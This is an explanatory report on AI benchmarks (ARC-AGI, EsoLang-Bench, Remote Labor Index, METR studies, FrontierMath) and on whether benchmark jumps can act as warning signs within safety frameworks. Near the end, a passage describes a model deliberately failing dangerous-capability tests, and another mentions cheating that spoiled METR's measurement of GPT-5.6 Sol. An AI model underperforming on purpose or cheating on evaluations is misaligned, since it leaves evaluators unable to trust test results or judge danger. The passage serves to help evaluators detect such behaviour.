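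ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from the foundation that runs the tests, presents o3's score of 75.7% on 100 private puzzles as a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. It also gives reasons for caution. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training. A combination of programs from a public competition had reached 81% on a private set of puzzles, so a system needn't be generally capable to score that high. Leaks are a less likely explanation for o3's score, because the 100 puzzles were private. o3 scored 82.8% on 400 public puzzles, and the 7-point gap could be chance.

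ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the format but used puzzles that were harder for models and still easy for people. Before the release, ARC Prize expected that o3 might score under 30%, compared with over 95% for a smart person. ARC-AGI-3, released in spring 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The agent gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

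| Version | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020); 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% (o3 preview, December 2024); 98.5% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 30% (forecast for o3) | 52.9% (GPT-5.2, December 2025); 89.2% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026); 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0% to 0.37% (four leading models, spring 2026) | 7.8% (GPT-5.6, July 2026); 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 99.95% (GPT-6, September 2026) |

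High scores took about five years to appear on the first version of ARC-AGI, a little over a year on the second and about half a year on the third. The launch scores for ARC-AGI-3 come from Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*, and the scores from June 2026 onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The score for GPT-5.2 comes from AI Stats, a website that collects published results.

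The jump from 7.8% to 99.95% in eight weeks looks larger than it was. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses the developer's own software features, which also let the model keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the first and 99.9% in the second. The second set-up seems to have been new in September, so GPT-5.6's 7.8% probably comes from the standard one. If so, the gain within the standard set-up was about 55 points rather than 92.

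The scoring method may also have made the jump steeper. ARC-AGI-3 gives credit for using few actions as well as for finishing a level, so a model that takes many actions scores lower than its completion rate suggests. That inefficiency was gone by September, when GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in the second set-up.

ARC Prize calls the result a step change in the capabilities of leading models. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose much less. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 on the index and GPT-6 Astra at 166. The index rises about 15 points a year, so a four-point gain is roughly three months' progress in two months. GPT-6 Astra probably made an unusually large gain in learning unfamiliar games and a more ordinary one overall.

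### What a fall and a recovery can show

When scores collapse on a successor test, the old score probably did not measure the ability as broadly as people assumed. But test makers usually look for tasks that current models fail, so some of the drop comes from how the tasks were chosen. ARC-AGI-2, for example, was designed to be harder for AI. The drop on ARC-AGI-3 is more informative because that test requires exploration, which the earlier puzzles did not.

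Recent results also show that models with similar scores on the older versions can score very differently on the newest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.4% and Inkling 2 Small scores 2.6%. Different set-ups may explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it, since GPT-6 Astra scored at least 17.5% in the standard set-up at every effort setting.

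A quick recovery in scores shows that the new test was within reach of current methods, but not how developers closed the gap. They may have built models that are better at exploring in general, or trained existing ones on many similar games. Scores from the day of release are the cleanest evidence because nobody has had time to practise. For ARC-AGI-3, those scores showed that the models of spring 2026 lacked the skill it tests, but they didn't indicate how long the next generation would lack it.

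### Programming in rare languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) kept the problems the same and changed the programming language. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, and asked five models to solve them in languages that hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck has eight commands, Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like a play. The code-sharing site GitHub has about 685,000 projects labelled Python and 11 labelled Shakespeare. AI developers also have little commercial reason to train models on such languages.

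The models received each language's documentation. Some versions of the test added worked examples, or up to five rounds in which the model could see what its program did and correct it. A program counted only if it passed all six of a problem's tests. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. GPT-5.4 had the best result in any of the rare languages, solving nine problems (11.2%) with feedback from its failed programs.

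Sharma and Chopra show convincingly that near-perfect scores in popular programming languages don't carry over to every language, but their results don't measure how much reasoning lies behind those scores. A programmer who can solve a problem in Python can usually learn to solve it in another ordinary language. The languages in this test, however, are difficult on purpose, and a good human programmer would also do worse in them, at least at first. The drop in scores is therefore too ambiguous to show that the models had only memorised Python. Scarcity of training data also doesn't predict which languages the models scored highest in. They did best in Befunge-98, which has 86 labelled projects, while no model solved anything in Whitespace, which has 125.

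The results may also be out of date. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the five models, scored below 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, and their successors almost completed it within months. A newer model might do much better in the rare languages, especially if it could first write a program to translate Python into them.

### Paid projects

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents whole projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched in late 2025, and that the top score was still below 5% by mid-2026. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported a score of 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

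Scores on ARC-AGI-2 had risen from about 50% to about 90% while the Remote Labor Index had barely changed. Someone who relied on ARC-AGI-2 would have expected agents to do freelance work well before they could, while someone who relied on the index would have been surprised by November. The index's scoring probably explains part of this difference. One serious fault fails a project, so quality can improve for a long time before the score does, as with the 20-step tasks.

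Anthropic tested its own model, and a change of graders or set-up could explain some of the rise since mid-2026. Such a change is a weaker explanation for the gap between the three models in Anthropic's comparison, if Anthropic tested them all the same way. On ARC-AGI-2 the three score within two points of each other (GPT-6 95.0%, Fable 5.2 93.8%, Opus 5.5 93.3%), yet Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many freelance projects. This fits one reviewer's impression. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for long, complex or difficult tasks.

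### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tried to use AI models to do some of its own work. In an early attempt, one of its researchers picked three tasks from his job and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get agents to do it. The agents failed all three. Epoch then built a larger set of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% of the available marks.

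By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the general index and had set a record of 170 on the mathematics version, but it was three points behind on the software version. The two models still tied on the work test.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that were nearly tied at the top of the index. On the work test, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. No model met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

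Reports can average 82% even if none of them meets the standard. A report that earns most of the marks but misses the main finding may need so much checking and rewriting that a manager would not accept it from an employee. The average is the better measure of progress, but the pass rate is a better guide to whether the organisation could do without a person.

The test covers one small research group, whose own staff set the standard, so the 17-point gap could be quite different in another workplace. It is still good evidence that models with equal index scores can perform differently at work. OpenAI's later model ranks higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra but did not improve on the 65% average that Astra reached in October, although the two rounds may not be strictly comparable.

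Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark gains outpace economic effects. Test makers calibrate benchmarks against earlier models instead of people and favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the tests. A benchmark question also usually supplies the task details and relevant background, which a model doing real work has to find out for itself.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

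Besides having leaked and flawed tasks, SWE-bench Verified has the problem that a fix can pass the hidden tests and still be unacceptable to the software's maintainers. In a study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 fixes by five models. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written a fix.

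The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, partly because such judgements are subjective. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate becomes 50% of the human level. After this correction, the models' scores were still on average 24 points lower than under the automatic grader (standard error 2.7 points). The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

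Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A human developer would normally get comments on such a fix and revise it, but the models had only one attempt. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Many of the rejected fixes might have passed if the models had been given feedback or better instructions.

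The maintainers' scores also rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones. This would matter to anyone who uses a benchmark's trend to forecast usefulness, but the evidence is weak. Among the leading models alone, the difference shrinks to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

In one case the automatic score did not reflect an improvement. Of 95 tasks, Claude Opus 4 passed 60 and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 63, a difference that could easily be chance. But the reviews showed that the newer model mainly wrote better code. The newest model in the study is Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current models.

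### Are developers faster with AI?

METR has also measured how long programmers take with and without AI. In its trials, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) compares the original trial with a second one.

| Developers | Start | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
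| Original group | February 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 from the original group | August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The first result surprised many people, since models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. The second trial points towards a speed-up, but both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks for which AI probably saves the most time, so the true speed-up is likely larger. Task times also became hard to measure when developers did something else while an agent worked.

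Developers' own estimates are higher. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed and an increase of between 1.4 and 2 times in the value of their work. They thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The first trial found a slowdown at about that time, but its participants believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The survey covered different people, but the trial participants' overestimate is a good reason to discount its figures.

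Another approach starts from the amount of code that developers produce. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree, estimates what this means for a researcher's whole output. The simplest version is

increase in output = (increase in code)^(share of working time spent on code)

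If researchers used to spend half their time on code, the result is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. But AI may write more lines for the same purpose. If it writes 1.83 times as many, which was METR's rough estimate for early-2025 models, code output has grown 4.4-fold rather than 8-fold, and the result is 2.1. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

An estimate for OpenAI's programmers has a similar weakness. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long each day's work by 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would have taken without AI. The estimate was over 24 hours for 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats this as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or something different.

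Together, the studies make it very likely that programmers actually got faster between early 2025 and mid-2026. They don't support a precise estimate of how much, and none shows that a given rise in programming benchmark scores produces a given gain in output.

### Mathematics

The confirmation is clearer in mathematics. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that o3 solved 25.2% of FrontierMath in December 2024, and according to an October 2026 review of AI forecasts by the writer Benjamin Todd, models reached 94% by September 2026. The later correction of faulty problems explains some of the rise. If about 42% of the original problems could not earn credit, o3 earned roughly 43% of the available credit, and the best score still more than doubled.

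In the same year, AI systems helped to solve problems whose answers nobody knew. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) checked several well-known lists of open problems and found three that AI had helped to resolve by August:

- A counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, about when polynomial maps can be reversed, in three or more dimensions. It came from the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable.
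- Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100.
- An OpenAI model settled half of another problem on Green's list by constructing a group, a basic object in algebra, with a property that no known group had.

METR called this weak evidence of acceleration because so few problems on such lists are solved in any year. Later results have strengthened the evidence. In August, six of the seven Millennium Prize problems were still open. In September, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. In November, AI helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis.

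A model that proves an open conjecture cannot be recalling the proof, because none has been published. It may combine published methods, as mathematicians do, but leaked answers, a clue in the options or a generous answer key cannot produce a correct proof. If the high FrontierMath scores had come mainly from such causes, new theorems would have been very unlikely. The theorems show that the ability is real, and the benchmark shows that it extends beyond a few successes that companies chose to announce.

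### How far does the confirmation extend?

Proofs are unusually easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, and a counterexample like the one to the Jacobian conjecture needs only a calculation. This makes unreliable models useful. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%

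In mathematics, a checker can find the success and discard the failures, but if a model writes 500 research plans and five are excellent, somebody has to read them all to find those five. The same model could therefore be extremely productive in mathematics and of little use for planning research. Easy checking also helps in training, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. Gains in mathematics are therefore weaker evidence about work that only an expert can judge, such as the research tasks in Epoch AI's test.

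But progress isn't always fast where results are easy to check. METR also looked at seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including contests to train small models quickly and the chess program Stockfish. Most of these improvements can be checked by timing a run or playing a series of games, yet none of the seven records showed a clear acceleration by August 2026. The discovery of software weaknesses, by contrast, had sped up sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, recorded 39 vulnerabilities in 2026 by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025.

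METR suggests that people may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities, that models may be better suited to some fields, or that AI companies may be keeping their improvements in algorithms secret. If secrecy is the main reason, the gains have spread further than the public record shows. Otherwise, models that scored almost 100% on a hard mathematics benchmark had made little visible difference to a neighbouring field where results are just as easy to check.

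## Can a benchmark jump serve as a warning sign?

Evidence from real work usually arrives months after a benchmark score, and some decisions can't wait for it. A developer has to decide before release whether a new model is dangerous, and a government may need years to prepare for much more capable AI. A jump on the right benchmark would help if everyone recognised it as an alarm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in the 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that there will never be such an alarm.

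### The fire alarm argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do practically any intellectual task at least as well as people can. Yudkowsky's argument starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because nobody wants to look frightened, so people act calm and take the calm of others as a sign of safety. Visible smoke is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, but the alarm lets people leave without embarrassment because they all know the others have heard it too. He expected many signs that AGI was approaching, but no signal that would let people act on them without embarrassment.

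One of his reasons is that experts are bad at judging what AI will remain unable to do. At a conference where most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another named Winograd schemas and was confident that nobody would reach 80% or 90%. The best results on them were then between 50% and 60%, and a few months later a paper reported up to 70%.

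The panellist was right, but not by much. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that the forecast had a year left, and scores did not pass 80% until late 2019, six months after the record reached 72.5%. Someone who planned to react once scores passed 75% would have had a few months at most before they passed 80%.

Historical breakthroughs have also surprised the people closest to them. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. These men were leading the work, so outsiders were even less likely to foresee the breakthroughs. A breakthrough can also seem as distant just before it happens as it did years earlier. If it has a 5% chance of happening each year, the expected wait stays at 20 years until it happens.

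Yudkowsky also argues that the first impressive feats will be misleading. People don't know how much ability a task requires or how easily a program can do it without that ability, so the earliest feats tend to be the ones whose difficulty they overestimated most. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mainly that a program can play chess superbly with narrow techniques. AlphaGo impressed him more because it applied fairly general methods to Go. But people could still argue that Go was easier than expected, and he thinks they will be able to say something similar about every sign before AGI.

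Events since then mostly fit this prediction. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats that people proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has now achieved them all, and none brought wide agreement that AGI was near. The release of ChatGPT came closest to doing so. It made the public much more aware of AI, and attention to AI safety increased greatly afterward.

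This argument is more about agreement than evidence. A warning sign that people can dispute may still raise the probability of a danger from 5% to 30%. That is enough for an evaluator to act on, but it may not be enough for governments or companies that will only act together.

### Signs named in advance

Some of the selection problem disappears if people name the sign beforehand. Suppose that ten feats seem to require general intelligence, and that each has an independent 20% chance of yielding to some narrow trick. The probability that at least one of them does is

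1 − 0.8^10 = 89%

News that AI has achieved one of the ten then provides almost no evidence of general progress. Even if general progress made such news certain, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.89, or 1.1. If researchers had picked one feat in advance and AI achieved it, the ratio would be 1 / 0.2, or 5.

In 2020, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed a list of such signs, which he called canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air. They were AI that formulates its own learning problems, cars that drive as well as people, AI doctors that can do the whole job, and AI that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. He excluded victories in games because, he argued, people had done most of the work of framing the problem. He thought AI was not close to any of the four milestones, and that if it reached one, there would be ample time to design off-switches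 and decide what AI must never do.

*Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about…"* accepts most of the canaries but disputes that they would leave ample time to prepare. One canary is an AI doctor. A doctor's job combines so many abilities that an AI able to do it would probably be close to human level in general. Preparing for that could take many years, so waiting for the canary would be like funding disease control only once an epidemic had begun. This objection is hard to answer because an alarm is useful only if it leaves people enough time to respond, and Etzioni estimated neither how much time the canaries would give nor how much people would need.

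People who watch consumer products for a warning sign can also miss it, because it may appear in research systems first. To show that one canary was still alive, he told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa did not know. But a research system had already scored 90.1% on Winograd schemas the previous November.

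Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, tried to replace intuition with a method:

1. Ask experts which milestones lie on the way to some major event, such as AI that performs like an average adult on the mental skills that jobs require.
2. Draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to those that it makes possible.
3. Choose as canaries the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and those that block the only path to something important.

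Cremer and Whittlestone tried this with interviews in which 25 experts described the main limits of machine learning. From the resulting map, they identified three candidate warning signs: representations that separate the parts of an input so that a system can recombine them, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things that cannot be seen, such as intentions. They drew the map's arrows themselves, so they present the result only as an illustration. They also warn that a good map could speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on.

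Unlike most lists of warning signs, the method gives a reason to watch one ability instead of another. But somebody would have to build a benchmark for "flexible memory", and a jump on that benchmark could again come from leaks, shortcuts or practice. Even now, it is hard to say whether today's models have passed all three of these milestones, or when they did.

### Alarms have to be built

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) doubts that society needs one unmistakable sign. Even literal fire alarms don't reliably work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. People often leave because someone in authority insists, because the noise is unbearable, or because the alarm woke them up.

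Concern about other dangers has usually grown gradually. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer and investigated. In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were depleting it, and several countries then banned them. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, also began with a few people and grew despite opposition from other scientists. Grace thinks fear of embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it.

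Grace points out that it is easier to raise a concern by citing something outside one's own judgement, such as what GPT-3 can do, than by saying that AI seems scary. On this view, a benchmark jump can be useful even if colleagues dispute what it means, because the person who brings it up doesn't have to defend a private hunch.

Gradual concern may not be enough for AI, because it has to grow faster than the danger. The top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to almost 100% in eight weeks, much faster than the ozone layer deteriorated. Past risks may also have lacked clear alarms only because nobody paid to build them.

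Grace agrees that alarms are things people build. Someone decides long before a fire how much smoke should set off the alarm and what everyone must then do. It is easier to be cautious when writing such a rule than when standing in a smoky room and trying to look calm. AI developers have tried to build similar alarms by writing documents that set out which capabilities would require which precautions.

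### Benchmarks in safety frameworks

Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. GovAI adds that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

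When Anthropic substantially rewrote its framework in February 2026, it described the framework as voluntary and said that two years of use had revealed shortcomings as well as benefits (Anthropic, 2026). The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around a safety roadmap and risk reports, sets rules for external review, and discusses the old safety levels in an appendix. A risk report lets the company weigh many kinds of evidence, so it suits ambiguous test results better than a fixed trigger does, but it also leaves the company more room to decide what the results mean.

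These frameworks usually define a threshold by what a model could do in the world. For example, in OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model reached the "high" level for biological and similar weapons if it gave people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a threat. No benchmark measures that directly, so a score is only evidence of whether a model has reached the threshold.

Failing a test is usually much stronger evidence that a model is harmless than passing is that it's dangerous. Suppose a dangerous ability requires a certain skill, and evaluators test for that skill. Nearly every dangerous model will pass, but so will many harmless models that have the skill but lack the ability's other requirements. For illustration, the table assumes a 20% starting probability that a model is dangerous, and pass rates of 95% for dangerous models and 50% for harmless ones.

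| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the test | 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 | 2.4% |
| Passes the test | 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 | 32% |

A low score nearly rules out the danger, but even after a high score, the danger is less likely than not. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 on five of the seven machine learning problems in METR's RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that this doesn't mean AI can automate AI research, because the problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves enormous programs and many tasks at once.

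Once every new model passes, the test can no longer rule anything out. Esposito and Zhang describe this with a formula for how well a question separates leading models, which in simplified form is

usefulness = closeness × (1 − exposure)

Closeness is highest when a question's difficulty equals the models' capability. Exposure measures, from 0 to 1, how predictable leaks and targeted training have made the question. A benchmark's validity is the weighted sum over its questions, and the random error in its scores is inversely proportional to that sum. If nobody adds harder questions, the error grows as models improve and dangerous abilities become more likely. Writing such questions requires scarce experts, and Esposito and Zhang expect the cost to rise at an increasing rate. They also expect private test makers to spend too little, because most of the benefit goes to others, and recommend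 public funding and protected pools of new questions.

Developers and evaluators then have to rely on judgement. METR had to when cheating prevented it from getting a usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic had to when its estimate of how much progress had accelerated ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how such a judgement can develop. The company first announced that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. After it gathered more evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that the model had reached that level. A model meets this threshold if it can discover new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks, with no human directing the individual steps. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level, and the company responded with stronger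 safeguards. The early, uncertain finding was useful because it led to further tests before the release. But in August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after Astra came close to the threshold. A threshold is less reassuring if a company can change it as its model approaches it, although the company may also have learned that the old threshold was wrong.

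### The costs of the two errors

An evaluator who has to decide whether to act on a jump can make two mistakes, responding to a danger that isn't there or missing one that is. If p is the probability of danger, acting has the lower expected cost when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. The threshold is 1% if a miss is 100 times as bad, and 17% if it is 5 times as bad. These figures assume that acting prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the 5% threshold rises to 9%.

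A jump can therefore justify a response even if it is only weak evidence of danger. Suppose the probability of danger was 4% before the jump, or odds of 1 to 24, and the jump has a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds become 1 to 12, and the probability rises to about 8%. A broad and dangerous gain is still very unlikely, but doing nothing is now worse on average than responding.

Etzioni objected that arguments of this kind can justify almost anything if the possible loss is large enough, like Pascal's wager that one should believe in God because hell would last forever. The formula does have this property, since the threshold falls towards zero as the loss from a miss grows without limit. The reply to his article was that the probabilities at issue are not tiny. People wear seat belts and insure their houses against less likely events. This is a fair answer when the probability is 5%, but much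 less so when it is one in a million, where the estimate is mostly guesswork.

Repeated false alarms are a more practical problem. If 8% of alarms are real, about 12 in 13 are false, and people stop listening. Grace collected messages from people ignoring alarms in an airport, a hospital and a subway station. She also recalls evacuating an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that the last alarm hardly worried her. In AI, false alarms can delay products and waste safety work. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation required, a large waste if the danger turns out not to exist.

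A simple model shows how quickly lost trust adds up. Suppose each false alarm makes people 10% less likely to respond to the next one. If a share p of alarms is real, the first real one gets a response with probability

p / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − p))

If one alarm in 13 is real, only 45% of the real dangers would get a response, even though the alarm sounded for every one.

An investigation can solve much of this problem because it takes far fewer resources than a full response. In the 8% case, suppose the evaluator can run a held-out test that confirms a real gain with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.15. The table gives the expected loss of each choice, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 20.

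| Response to the jump | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.54 |
| Act at once | 0.92 |
| Run the test, and act only if it confirms the gain | 0.29, plus the cost of the test |

The test is worth running unless it costs more than about 60% as much as a full false alarm. A positive result raises the probability of danger to one in three, so people hear far fewer false alarms and, by the same formula, would respond to 83% of real alarms instead of 45%. Because the test misses a tenth of the real dangers, people would respond to 75% of them overall, still well above 45%.

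Cremer and Whittlestone also favour a low threshold for monitoring, because they think spending slightly too much on false signs is better than missing a major change. They acknowledge that a wrong canary could waste resources or distract from more important problems. Their argument is persuasive for monitoring, which is inexpensive and mostly invisible to the public, but it doesn't justify an equally low threshold for public warnings or for halting development.

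### When a low score is wrong

A low score is more reassuring when evaluators have tried hard to get a high one. In the earlier table, a dangerous model failed the test only 5% of the time. If evaluators allow too little time, leave out a useful tool or write a poor prompt, it might fail 40% of the time. If harmless models still fail half the time, a low score would then reduce the probability of danger only from 20% to 17%. Evaluators can guard against this by using the best set-up they know of and retesting when someone finds a better one. A user may have months to improve a set-up that evaluators had days to try, so a result just below the threshold provides little reassurance.

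Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might fail it on purpose, and extra time or better tools won't help if the model isn't trying. Averaging over many runs won't help either, since the failures are not random. One warning sign is a score on the dangerous task far below what the model's other scores predict. Evaluators can also train the model further on similar tasks. If its score rises much faster than such training would normally explain, the model probably had the ability already. Neither check is conclusive, because the model may have a real weakness in that area, or may be underperforming on the comparison tests too.

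Developers may have reasons to prefer low scores on these tests. Many of the forecasters in Epoch AI's study expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores on Cybench, the set of security puzzles, because such scores would attract scrutiny. They seem to have overestimated this reluctance, since reported scores rose well above the median forecast. The possible incentive is still a reason to have someone other than the developer run the tests.

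### Did forecasters expect the jumps?

How seriously to take a jump also depends on how likely a real gain was beforehand, and recent forecasts of progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

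Todd's own forecasts were higher than most. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Corrections to the benchmark's faulty problems explain part of this miss, but 94% on the corrected version still corresponds to about 55% on the original. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year before that.

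He gives two reasons for these misses. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread low scores. On an S-shaped curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, although it looks like almost nothing.

The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium problems. Their median answer was around 2054, but OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving problems with known answers and making new discoveries. OpenAI's o3 reached 25% on FrontierMath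 in the same month as the survey, and that jump would have been a good warning 21 months before the Millennium result.

Nearly all these misses come from the same period of unexpectedly fast progress, so they are not independent. A forecaster who now raises every estimate to compensate will overshoot if the pace slows. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

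Other groups did better. Epoch AI examined a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, forecast what would happen by the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
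| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were far from typical. Half of them expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Still, their benchmark forecasts were mostly close. The only benchmark score they overestimated was SWE-bench Verified, where flawed tasks may have kept the score down. They were less accurate about the dangers, giving only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did.

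Experts don't always underestimate AI progress. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the predictions that 352 AI researchers had made about 32 milestones some six years earlier and judged them about right overall. But Yudkowsky had noted that the same researchers' longer forecasts were unstable. One group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people within 121 years, while another group, asked about every *task*, gave the same odds for 44 years.

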